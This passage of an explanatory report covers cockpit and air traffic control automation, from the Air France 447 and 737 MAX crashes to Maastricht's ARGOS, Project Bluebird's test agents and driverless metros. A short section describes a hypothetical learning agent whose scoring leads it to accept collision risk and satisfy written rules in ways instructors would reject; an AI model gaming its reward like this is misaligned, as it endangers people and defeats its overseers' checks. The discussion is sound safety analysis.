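The BEA found that the copilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. "Lost skill" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because they may never have had the skill. Bainbridge feared this would happen to later generations of operators. But crews on other flights had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the sudden handover did not make a crash inevitable.

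### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could push the nose down for about nine seconds, and if the reading stayed high, it did so again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

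On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators traced the error to a repair shop's calibration. The captain countered MCAS, the software pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

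Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The fault was therefore survivable, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, assuming that crews would recognise unwanted tail movement and switch the motor off quickly, whatever the cause. The faulty sensor also triggered alerts about speed and altitude and a false stall warning that shook the control column, so the pilots had to find one problem among several alarms.

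On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond if MCAS, the aircraft's automatic flight-control software, wrongly pushed the nose down. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that it was a cause but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including the failure to control the speed.

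The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the nose gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

### Four mechanisms

People often cite these accidents as examples of a single problem, but at least four mechanisms were involved.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example | Would closer monitoring help? |
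|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected handover | Automation stops, and a person has to act without an up-to-date picture | Air France 447 | Partly, since the crew would know which nose angle and power had been working |
| Hidden action | Software does something the operator doesn't know it can do | 737 MAX | Very little, since the pilots could see the effects but not the cause |
| Mode confusion | The operator thinks the automation is in a different mode | Asiana at San Francisco | Yes, if the operator checks the mode or the speed |
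| Lost skill | The operator lacks the practice to do the job by hand | Air France 447 | No |

The 737 MAX crashes fit Bainbridge's argument least well. The pilots were flying by hand when MCAS acted, so they were not out of the loop in her sense. The main fault was a design that let MCAS move the tail repeatedly based on one unchecked sensor, although Bainbridge had also warned that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble. More manual practice might have helped the pilots hold the aircraft level for longer, but they would not have learned from it what was pushing the nose down.

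### When controllers become monitors

In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman compared active control with passive monitoring. Eighteen controllers worked simulated free-flight traffic at moderate and high density, sometimes keeping the aircraft apart themselves and sometimes only watching for conflicts while the pilots were responsible for separation. Passive monitoring and heavy traffic both made them worse at detecting conflicts. The controllers were monitoring pilots rather than software, but in both arrangements someone or something else makes the decisions.

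In a similar simulation for the FAA, controllers who only monitored were less aware of the traffic, and their awareness fell further as their workload rose. They did not notice any decline, so they might not know when to ask for help.

Ms Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). When the automation failed, those who had been using more of it were worse at detecting collisions. Her participants learned the task for the experiment, so professional controllers might have coped better.

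Automated advice can improve a control room's average performance while making controllers worse at catching the tool's mistakes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers software that pointed out conflicts. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would conflict, either alone or with advice that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy rose when the advice was correct and fell when it was incorrect.

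Pilots can use the time that automation frees to think ahead, but their minds can also wander. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner and Schooler had 18 pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator and asked them what they were thinking about. With more automation, 56% of their thoughts were about the flight more broadly, such as planning ahead, compared with 29% with less automation. But when everything was going to plan, about a fifth of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight.

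The European MINIMA project tried to restore controllers' attention when it faded. For *Evaluation Results* (2018), Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues recruited 15 Italian controllers to supervise highly automated traffic around a simulated airport, and analysed the results for 13. Each worked two 45-minute sessions wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity. Software estimated the controller's vigilance from these recordings. In an earlier test on five controllers, it had distinguished high from low vigilance about 82% of the time.

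In one session, the automation did most of the work throughout. In the other, the software checked every five minutes whether the controller's vigilance had been mostly low. If so, it gave them some of the traffic to manage by hand or drew their attention to aircraft they had not been monitoring. Once their vigilance recovered, the automation resumed those tasks.

The controllers' vigilance scores were higher when the software returned tasks to them (p = 0.042), and they looked at newly arriving aircraft sooner. But they did not keep the aircraft apart any better. The difference in conflict-free time was borderline significant (p = 0.050) and favoured the session without the intervention. Berberian and colleagues urged great caution about that result. Some controllers thought the simulator was ignoring their instructions and may have stopped giving them, and there were few conflicts to detect.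 The vigilance result is also weakened because the same brain measurement was used to trigger the intervention and to assess its success. The trial therefore supports the idea that busier controllers are more alert, but not that they would handle a failure better.

Recent studies of skill come from other professions. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others. This supports Bainbridge's claim that people acquire working knowledge by doing the work, although the study measured learning over a single short task.

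Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied already skilled doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Neither study can show how quickly a controller would lose the ability to separate traffic, but together they make it harder to dismiss the concern as one that applied only to 1980s control rooms.

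### Newer airliners crash less

Accident rates have fallen as airliners have become more automated, though the difficulty of supervising automation might have been expected to raise them. In its regular statistical analysis of accidents, Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations, each with a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. The third introduced electronic displays and flight management computers in the 1980s, and the fourth added computerised controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits. The fourth generation now averages well under one fatal accident per 10 million flights.

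Boeing tracks accidents that killed people and destroyed the aircraft. Over their lifetimes, the first 737s, from the 1960s, have had about 0.9 of these accidents per million flights. The rate is about 0.3 for the 1980s versions, which include the 737-300 that confused the pilots Sarter and Woods studied, and less than 0.1 for those introduced in the late 1990s.

Automation did not produce all of the roughly tenfold improvement. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, and simulators, weather forecasts and maintenance improved. Airlines in richer countries also tend to buy new aircraft and sell their old ones to operators with fewer resources, who may fly them into more difficult airports. Comparing aircraft generations over the same calendar years removes some of these differences, but not those in operators and airports. Comparing generations within a single airline would remove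 more, but hardly any airline has had enough fatal accidents to make that comparison.

"Automation" also covers very different equipment. Terrain warnings have prevented many crashes into mountains, and they leave the pilot in control. TCAS orders have probably prevented collisions. The accident rates combine the effects of these tools with those of an autopilot that flies nearly the whole trip, so they give little guidance on how much of the job to automate.

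They do show that Bainbridge's argument isn't enough to predict whether a system will become more dangerous. She explained why people may fail when they have to take over, but the accident rate also depends on how often they have to. Suppose that a crew must take over from a failing system on 1 in 1,000 flights, and that 1 in 1,000 of those takeovers ends in a crash. That is one crash per million flights. Now suppose that better automation needs rescuing on only 1 in 100,000 flights, but that its less practised crews crash in 1 of every 50 takeovers. The rate is then

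$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} = \frac{1}{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

In this invented example, pilots are 20 times worse at taking over from the automation, yet flying is five times safer. If they had kept their old skill, there would be only one crash per 100 million flights, so training is still very valuable.

This is also why a new kind of accident can appear while average safety improves. Automation prevents many accidents of the older kinds, so a larger share of those that remain begin with a handover or with an operator's confusion about which mode the system is in.

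Sometimes the new hazard outweighs the benefit. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights before regulators grounded it in March 2019. That rate, above 2 per million, was worse than that of the first 737s. Software with authority over the controls helped cause both crashes, but they do not appear in the fourth generation's excellent record. Airbus counts the MAX as a third-generation aircraft because it lacks the fourth generation's full set of automatic protections.

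The record of cockpit automation is encouraging for automated traffic control, but it doesn't apply directly, because a crew that takes over from the automation has one aircraft to fly, while a controller may have to take over a whole sector.

### Remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Pilots can do this during departures and approaches, but mostly not while cruising, when the rules generally require the autopilot to hold altitude. Crews have to practise for a case like Air France 447 in a simulator. American regulators have since required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls.

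Practice at the controls may not be enough. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. In a 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots who had trained with unpredictable, varied scenarios handled a later surprise better than pilots who had known what to expect in training. A controller who takes over the same quiet sector at the same time each day would probably gain less than one who has to handle unexpected failures in a simulator.

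Designers improve displays mainly to reduce mode confusion. A display showing the planned descent and why the aircraft was staying level would have helped the crew whose aircraft slowed to 190 knots. But crews pay little attention to the standard mode labels when they don't expect a change, so designers have tried putting a coloured border around the speed or altitude reading, where pilots already look, to show whether the automation is controlling it.

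Displays of intent can't show an action the designers chose to leave out, and they mislead if they use the same faulty data as the automation. Bainbridge pointed out that people won't watch even a good display if it almost never shows a fault. She also suspected that people might learn less about a process from a display so clear that they never have to think about it.

Another idea is to have software solve conflicts the way the individual controller would. One controller might usually turn the aircraft that is behind, while another prefers to change altitudes. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, studied this as a way to get controllers to accept automated advice. In simulations for the same project, controllers accepted advice more often when it matched their own style, but they still rejected some suggestions that were recordings of their own earlier solutions.

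Higher acceptance is useful if controllers had been rejecting good advice, but it could be harmful if they start approving familiar-looking advice without checking it. Software that imitates a controller may also repeat that controller's mistakes, which makes it less useful as a second opinion, although controllers can follow its reasoning more easily. Bainbridge argued that if an operator must check a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow, even if other methods or speeds would be more efficient. In air traffic control, that could mean giving up some of the extra capacity that made automation attractive.

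Returning tasks to controllers, as MINIMA did, keeps them busy, but handing over traffic just when their attention is lowest is risky. A steadier arrangement would have controllers manage some flights throughout the shift while software manages the others. This would keep controllers in practice, though they might know very little about the software's flights if it failed. Planners at the Maastricht control centre also want to avoid passive monitoring.

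## Maastricht and Project Bluebird: software that makes the controller's decisions

The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It belongs to EUROCONTROL, an organisation of more than 40 states that coordinates European air traffic. The centre's planners want software to control the simplest flights by itself while controllers handle the others. In Britain, Project Bluebird has given software the exam that trainee controllers take in their first course. Both projects are still prototyping, but their software makes decisions that American tools such as SMART leave to people.

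### Two paths to full automation

Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describes three stages of automation. First, software helps people decide. Next, it makes most decisions while people monitor it. Finally, it controls the traffic and a few engineers supervise the system.

On Path A, software gradually takes over more functions for every flight, so the centre has to pass through the monitoring stage. On Path B, the centre fully automates a small, simple part of the traffic and then gradually expands that part, which is supposed to avoid the monitoring stage. Maastricht chose Path B. The FAA's three-stage AERA plan was closer to Path A.

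The main argument for Path B is the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) add that checking a computer's solution can take a controller as long as finding one, so approving proposals one by one may not save any work. On Path B, each flight is assigned to either the controller or the software, and neither has to approve what the other does.

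Hendrickx makes Path A look worse than it has to be, because he defines the monitoring stage as automation developed without enough attention to operators' needs. A centre on Path A could try to design that automation better. Path B also has a difficulty, because simple flights share the sky with complicated ones, whereas a metro line can have a tunnel to itself. A simple flight can also become complicated when a thunderstorm blocks its route.

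### How ARGOS is meant to work

The centre's software for Path B is ARGOS, short for ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System. According to Hendrickx, it must keep traffic free of conflicts, and the required distance between aircraft grows with the length of the prediction, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead. If ARGOS predicts that two aircraft at the same altitude will pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes, it has to change the plan, even though 5 miles would be enough when they pass.

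Like URET's margins, the extra 3 miles allow for prediction errors. They are just enough to cover a closing speed 22 knots higher than predicted for the whole eight minutes.

Within these limits, ARGOS should send each flight directly to the point where it leaves the sector and let it climb as early and descend as late as possible, which generally saves fuel. Its solutions also have to be stable, because software that recalculated everything with each radar update could keep changing its instructions to crews. Later requirements include avoiding active military areas and solving problems that involve several aircraft at once. The software also needs a digital version of the letters of agreement in which neighbouring centres settle how flights will cross their boundary.

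*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS's methods as heuristics, or practical rules, rather than the latest AI. Machine-learning models, trained in advance, support these rules by estimating an aircraft's speed and rate of climb or descent from details such as its type, operator and route, and the temperature. Engineers can still read the rules that choose an instruction, but a correct rule can produce a bad instruction if an estimate is wrong.

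ARGOS also has to sort flights into "basic" and "non-basic". According to de Rooij and colleagues, a basic flight needs little attention, such as one crossing the airspace at high altitude. A non-basic flight may need several changes of altitude or come near several other aircraft.

*Bridging Research and Operations* (Santurbano, 2023) reports that the centre handles more than 5,700 aircraft on busy days and that 80% of its traffic climbs or descends. If only level flights counted as basic, the software would get about 1,100 flights on a busy day. The true number could be higher, because a climb through empty airspace is also simple, or lower, because a level flight may cross a busy stream of traffic.

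### Clearances without a voice

ARGOS would send its clearances to the cockpit as text messages by data link, then check that the aircraft was set up to follow them. Suppose it clears a flight to climb to 35,000 feet. The pilot acknowledges the message and enters the altitude in the autopilot. The aircraft's transponder reports the selected altitude to the ground, where the software compares it with the clearance. If the pilot has entered 36,000 by mistake, the software can detect the error before the aircraft reaches that altitude. For a change of route, it would compare the clearance with the path that the aircraft's computer predicts and transmits.

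This is a stronger check than a spoken reply, since a pilot can repeat an instruction correctly and then enter the wrong number. Text also avoids the blocked and half-heard messages that contributed to the Washington collision. But the check can't show that the aircraft will climb as fast as predicted. Pilots may also take a while to answer a text, so data link is better suited to routine instructions than to emergencies.

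EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a more gradual use of the software, which would propose the best solutions to the controller and carry them out by itself only under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Starting at night, when traffic is light, makes sense because a single controller might be able to take over all the aircraft if the software failed. But light traffic is not always safe, as the Überlingen collision showed. Software could have watched both of the controller's workstations at once there, though it would have depended on the same slow radar picture.

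The controller may also become a weaker backup as the software improves. Hendrickx promises controllers less routine work, more time to train in simulators, and "less stress but more traffic". De Rooij and colleagues expect that controllers could use the time they save to work larger or busier sectors. In the long term, a computer might replace one of the two controllers who normally work a sector together. If the software failed, the remaining controller would have to take over more aircraft without a colleague's help.

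ARGOS was not yet in operation in January 2026, according to Carvell and colleagues. EUROCONTROL's *Contract Award Notice* (2026) shows that the centre was still working on a prototype on 23 July, when it signed a contract worth about €510,000 for a programmer to support it for up to three years, including extensions. ARGOS could have launched before then, since prototype work can continue after a first version enters service, but the notice gives no sign that it did.

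### Sharing one airspace, flight by flight

Before the centre can divide its traffic this way, it needs to know whether controllers can work alongside software that controls some of the aircraft. De Rooij and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht centre, tested this with six of the centre's controllers. Each worked the same 95-minute simulation of 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at a time. When a flight arrived, the controller either took it or gave it to the software, and could change that decision later.

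The software was deliberately simple. It kept its own flights apart by changing their altitudes and never turned them. If one of its flights came into conflict with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve it, because the researchers assumed that the software would have no information about the controller's plans.

Each flight had a coloured label with a suggestion that the controller keep it or delegate it to the software. For two controllers, the suggestion depended on how much the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others it depended on the sector. One controller got suggestions to keep every flight, and the last got suggestions to delegate every flight. Most of the controllers largely ignored these suggestions. All six delegated at least half of the flights in the airspace, and the software handled 77% of the total flight time.

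They had reported very low trust in this software after ten minutes of training, but found the arrangement acceptable after using it. They may have changed their minds as they saw it work, though it is also easier to take a chance when the aircraft are simulated.

The amount controllers delegated is awkward for Path B, which is supposed to keep them busy with real work. One controller let the software handle nearly everything for about an hour, then took back a substantial number of flights as a "test of the automation", which the researchers thought might have been a sign of boredom. Controllers who are free to delegate can apparently bring back the monitoring stage themselves.

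Delegating flights also removes less of the controller's work than the number of flights suggests. Among 20 aircraft there are 190 pairs that might conflict. If the software has $m$ of them and solves only the conflicts between its own flights, the controller is left with

$$190 - \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

pairs. With 10 flights delegated, that is 145 pairs, so giving away half the flights removes less than a quarter of the pairs. With 15 delegated, the controller has only 5 flights but is still responsible for 85 pairs, and 75 of those include an aircraft that the software is steering. Most pairs never come near each other, of course. The problem therefore shrinks if the centre gives the software flights that are unlikely to meet any of the controller's.

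The controllers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) reports that most of them rejected a division by sector and preferred one based on how flights affect each other. In a later experiment, De Rooij added single flights to real traffic situations and asked controllers to rate how complex each one was. Their ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights, so the centre may not need separate sorting rules for each controller. Complexity depended mostly on whether the flight might come near others.

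De Rooij's final experiment used more capable software and compared two ways of sorting flights, by their interactions and by the stream of traffic they belonged to. Controllers preferred sorting by interaction, which also slightly improved efficiency. But a flight's interactions can change when a neighbouring aircraft changes course, so a basic flight may not stay basic. Someone then has to decide whether to move it to the controller, who may know little about it, or leave it with software that was not meant to handle it. He concluded that the software should be able to give every instruction a controller can, and take account of the same agreements with neighbouring centres.

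The first experiment was small and made the software's job easy. There was no wind, and the simulated pilots obeyed instantly. Only 37 of the 104 flights (36%) changed altitude in the airspace, compared with the 80% Santurbano gives for the whole centre. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a flight can climb in one sector and be level in the next, but level traffic is easier for simple software to handle. The experiment also did not include a breakdown, so it can't show how well controllers would take over the software's flights.

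### The trainee's exam

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's en route air traffic. Carvell and colleagues argue that academic research on automated control has made slow progress because researchers simplify the job to suit their methods. Software can do well in a simplified simulation and still lack skills that a controller needs every day. The project therefore measures software against the standard that human controllers have to meet.

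Project Bluebird's simulator is a digital twin, a computer model that follows a real system closely and uses its data. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built it for the airspace that NATS's London centre controls, using records of more than 20 million flights (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). Software can control one sector while real traffic, recorded or live, fills the sectors around it. The twin can vary climb rates and speeds as they vary in reality, and delay the pilots' responses. It can also give the software a wind forecast that differs from the wind the aircraft fly in, which the software can't see.

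For the exam, the team used the twin to reproduce exercises from NATS's Basic course, which all its new trainees take. The course lasts five months and follows the British regulator's requirements. Trainees work through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and then take unseen test exercises. The software's developers could use the practice exercises freely, but not the test ones.

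Each program, or agent, controlled traffic in three 30-minute test exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and graded each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must get a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. Of the course's six competencies, the team tested safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It left out "human factors", which covers things like a trainee's resilience after a mistake, and communication, because the agents sent their instructions through a computer interface instead of speaking on the radio.

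The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying the training material. It works through a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or action. Its main rules keep aircraft safe and resolve conflicts, and a second set is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising altitude sooner.

The second agent, Falcon, searches for a good plan, representing each flight as a list of points and altitudes. An evolutionary algorithm produces a batch of variations, scores them for safety and efficiency, and uses the best ones to guide the next round. The plans usually improve over many rounds, but they can look strange to an instructor because the search doesn't favour the techniques that controllers learn.

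| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Falcon did well in coordination, which includes delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed altitude, because its developers required every plan to do this. Hawk missed three of these altitudes in January. Its developers then changed its rules so that it dealt with conflicts earlier and gave exit altitudes more priority, and it missed none in August.

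The improvement is real but may be partly specific to the exam. Hawk seems to have taken the same three exercises both times, and its developers had read the examiners' reports on its first attempt. A trainee who failed would also get feedback, but new exercises would better test whether Hawk had improved in general.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

Hawk failed the exam in August because of safety, although its aircraft do not seem to have come too close together. Carvell and colleagues quote an assessor who said it maintained separation throughout but gave one unsafe clearance and failed six times to "ensure" separation. They don't say which of Hawk's two attempts the comment refers to. Falcon received a similar comment that it had no losses of separation but had not ensured safety in several situations.

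Ensuring separation means the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and its pilot wants to climb to 36,000. Aircraft B is level at 34,000 feet on a crossing track, and the two will be within 5 nautical miles of each other in three and a half minutes. A normally climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, so it should pass 35,000 feet after two and a half minutes, with a minute to spare. A program that relies on this prediction can clear A straight to 36,000.

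But A may be heavier than the program assumes. If it climbs at 1,200 feet a minute, it will be at 34,200 feet when the two aircraft come within 5 miles, only 200 feet above B. Someone would have to notice and intervene. A controller with good technique would clear A only to 33,000 feet, then let it continue climbing once B was out of the way. If the radio failed after the first instruction, or the controller had to deal with something else, A would still level off 1,000 feet below B.

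The second method requires an extra instruction and uses a little more fuel. On most days it makes no difference to the outcome, so a count of lost separations doesn't show whether it was used. Three exercises last only 90 minutes in total. Even if no separation is lost in that time, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of two losses an hour, which would be a disaster in a real control centre. An examiner who sees six risky clearances in the same 90 minutes learns much more.

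The agents could probably learn the technique. The rule "never clear an aircraft through an occupied altitude unless the paths are already safely apart" is easy to write into rule-based software. It is harder to know when the extra caution is unnecessary, and a program that always took the safest option would delay aircraft and give many more instructions. Instructors also mark trainees on how well they balance caution against these delays and extra instructions.

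To check how reliable the examiners' judgement was, the team had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. Two standard measures of agreement, for which 1 would mean identical rankings, were 0.59 and 0.64. This agreement is much better than chance but only moderate, so a different instructor might have graded a borderline performance differently. The instructors agreed about as well on software as on people, which suggests that they could apply the same standard to both.

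Passing would have been only a first step, because the Basic course is the start of a controller's training and Medway is a made-up sector with agreements between sectors already filled in. The agents did not have to handle radio failures, misunderstandings or negotiations with a neighbouring controller. NATS employs the examiners and several of the developers, but both agents failed, so the test does not appear to have been biased in their favour. In June 2026, NATS demonstrated the project to other European control organisations in its research laboratory, but it has not brought the project into its control rooms.

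### Agents that learn

Neither Hawk nor Falcon learns from experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions in a simulator, receives points for good results, and over many attempts comes to prefer the actions that earned more. Training takes many thousands of hours of simulated traffic. Pepper and colleagues' twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, and at that speed 10,000 hours would take about two days. Researchers have already used it for reinforcement learning agents.

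In 2019, Brittain and Wei trained agents to adjust aircraft speeds in a dense simulated traffic flow, and reported that they resolved 99.97% of conflicts at crossing points and all of them where routes merged. Even the lower rate may not be good enough, because a centre with 1,000 conflicts a day would be left with an unresolved one about every three days. The simulated aircraft also had fixed routes and predictable behaviour. Pepper and colleagues warn that an agent trained on perfectly regular aircraft can learn their exact movements and then perform badly with real ones.

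The exam also points to a problem with the scoring. An agent might lose 1 point for each minute of delay and 1,000 for each loss of separation. In the example above, levelling off at 33,000 feet delays aircraft A by half a minute, while clearing it straight to 36,000 feet causes a loss of separation once in 10,000 times. The agent loses 0.5 points for the first choice and an average of $1{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 0.1$ points for the second, so it learns to take the risk. It would stop only if the penalty for a loss of separation were more than 5,000 points.

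A higher penalty helps with this one clearance but may make the agent too cautious elsewhere. Developers could instead give the agent points for ensuring separation, if they can define that precisely enough. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop such scoring rules from examiners' feedback. An agent could still learn to satisfy the written definition in ways an instructor would reject, so people would have to keep checking the agent.

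Language models are another option. In 2024, Andriuškevičius and Sun at Delft connected one to a traffic simulator, where it could look up information about aircraft, send them instructions and consult notes from earlier attempts. The best version solved almost all of 120 conflicts involving up to four aircraft, and explained its decisions in plain language. But controllers handle far more than four aircraft, and a fluent explanation does not prove that the model reached its decision that way. In 2025, Gould and colleagues, some of whom work on Bluebird, used language models to generate traffic scenarios for training controllers. This task is less risky because an instructor can discard a bad scenario before anyone uses it.

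### Europe's timetable

The European Union and the aviation industry develop new traffic systems through a partnership called SESAR. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* uses automation levels from 0 to 4, which are different from the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It gives the human a named role at each level from 1 to 4.

| Level | Human role | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
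| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Software shows the feasible options, and the person decides |
| 2 | Director | Software proposes the best solution, and the person improves it or decides otherwise |
| 3 | Supervisor | The person chooses which tasks or aircraft the software handles, and can override it |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Software runs the operation under supervision, and suggests a return to a lower level if it nears its limits |

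The plan is for European traffic control to be at level 0 in 2030, level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 in 2045. Going from almost no automation of decisions to full automation in 15 years is ambitious, given the history of AERA. DLR (2026), the German aerospace centre, puts research funding for the latest round of SESAR projects at just over €350 million, which covers automation and several other subjects.

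The roadmap combines the two paths by giving software more authority level by level, as on Path A, but limiting the highest level to a defined scope, as on Path B. Level 3 closely resembles the Delft experiment, in which controllers chose which flights the software handled. Level 3 also makes the controller responsible for watching those flights and overriding the software when necessary, which is the duty Maastricht hopes to avoid.

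At level 4, the software has to detect that it is approaching its limits while there is still time to hand over. That will be easier for some limits than for others. A program can count aircraft or measure the distance to a storm, but it may not detect that its estimates of climb performance have become unreliable.

### Responsibility and the rules

If software decides, the law has to settle who is responsible for its mistakes. According to a liability study for ARGOS that Hendrickx reports on, claims would be directed less at individual operators and more at organisations and manufacturers, and would depend less on negligence and more on whether the product was defective. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide. If ARGOS caused a collision by misjudging a climb, there might be no one in the control room who had been negligent, and the court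 would have to decide whether the software was defective.

Shared airspace complicates this. If the software climbs its aircraft towards one that the controller has just turned, both decisions may have been reasonable given what was known at the time. The manufacturer could argue that the controller should have resolved the conflict, and the controller could reply that the software created it.

Controllers' associations have long worried about controllers being blamed for a machine's decisions. IFATCA's policy is that automation should assist controllers, and that a controller should not be liable for a loss of separation that results from an automated system's advice. The six controllers at Delft also felt strongly that a human should ultimately be in charge. These wishes are easy to reconcile when software only advises, but harder when it controls some of the flights, because a person in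 charge of those flights would normally be answerable for them too. Path B would release controllers from that liability more clearly, but only if they actually give up responsibility for the flights they delegate.

Hendrickx planned to take ARGOS through the existing certification process. But De Rooij and colleagues wrote in 2024 that legal and certification barriers still prevented software from making decisions in tactical control.

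The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies such equipment, has a separate scale for systems that use AI. It has three main levels, each divided in two. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works with a person as a partner, and at level 3 it decides and acts largely by itself. The scale doesn't cover automation without AI, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation that way.

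The levels come from EASA's guidance and don't by themselves permit or forbid anything. Its detailed 2024 guidance on machine learning covered levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, so a developer of learned software that separates aircraft on its own had no agreed way to show that the software was safe. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The EU's AI Act affects the question only indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules.

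## Driverless metros: software that separates trains

Metro operators already use software to do the whole job of separating traffic, which Maastricht's planners want to automate flight by flight. Lille, in northern France, opened one of the first driverless metro lines in 1983. In 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, totalling about 1,000 kilometres, and Chinese cities have opened many more since. Trains are easier to keep apart than aircraft because they can only move forwards or backwards, other traffic can't enter their tunnels, and they can stop if something fails. Even so, failures of automatic control led to a collision that killed nine people in Washington in 2009 and an accident that injured 17 in Yokohama in 2019.

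### Grades of automation

Urban railways use a standard scale with five grades.

| Grade | Keeping trains apart | Driving | Doors and emergencies on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by looking ahead | Driver | Driver or other staff |
| 1 | Driver obeys signals, and equipment brakes the train if the driver breaks a limit | Driver | Driver or other staff |
| 2 | Software | Software, usually after the driver presses a start button | Driver |
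| 3 | Software | Software | Attendant, who need not sit at the front |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software and control-room staff |

Driverless metros use two kinds of software. Automatic train protection sets limits and applies the brakes if a train exceeds them. Automatic train operation drives the train within those limits. If the driving software fails, a train may miss its platform, but the protection software should still stop it before it reaches the train ahead.

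Automatic protection begins at grade 1, where a driver still operates the controls, so much of collision prevention is already automatic on lines that passengers think of as human-driven. London's Victoria line has had automatic driving since it opened in 1968, with a member of staff in the cab, and Washington's trains now run similarly. At grade 2, that person has the long spells of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about, while at grade 4 nobody on the train has to monitor it.

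### Fixed blocks

The older way to separate trains is to divide the track into fixed blocks and keep each train out of any block that another train occupies. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how this works on Washington's Metrorail, which has about 3,000 blocks. Main-line blocks are 39 to 1,565 feet long.

In a track circuit, a transmitter at one end of each block sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver no longer picks it up. The control system treats the block as occupied whenever the signal is missing. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the signal, so an empty block appears occupied, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them.

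Equipment near the track uses the pattern of occupied blocks to work out a speed limit for each train, then sends the limit through the rails. The limit might fall from 55 miles an hour to 45 and then to zero as a train gets closer to the one in front. If a train doesn't receive a limit for any reason, its limit becomes zero.

Fixed blocks waste space because the system can't detect where in a block a train is. The whole of a 300-metre block stays closed until the train's last wheels have left it.

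### Moving blocks and braking distance

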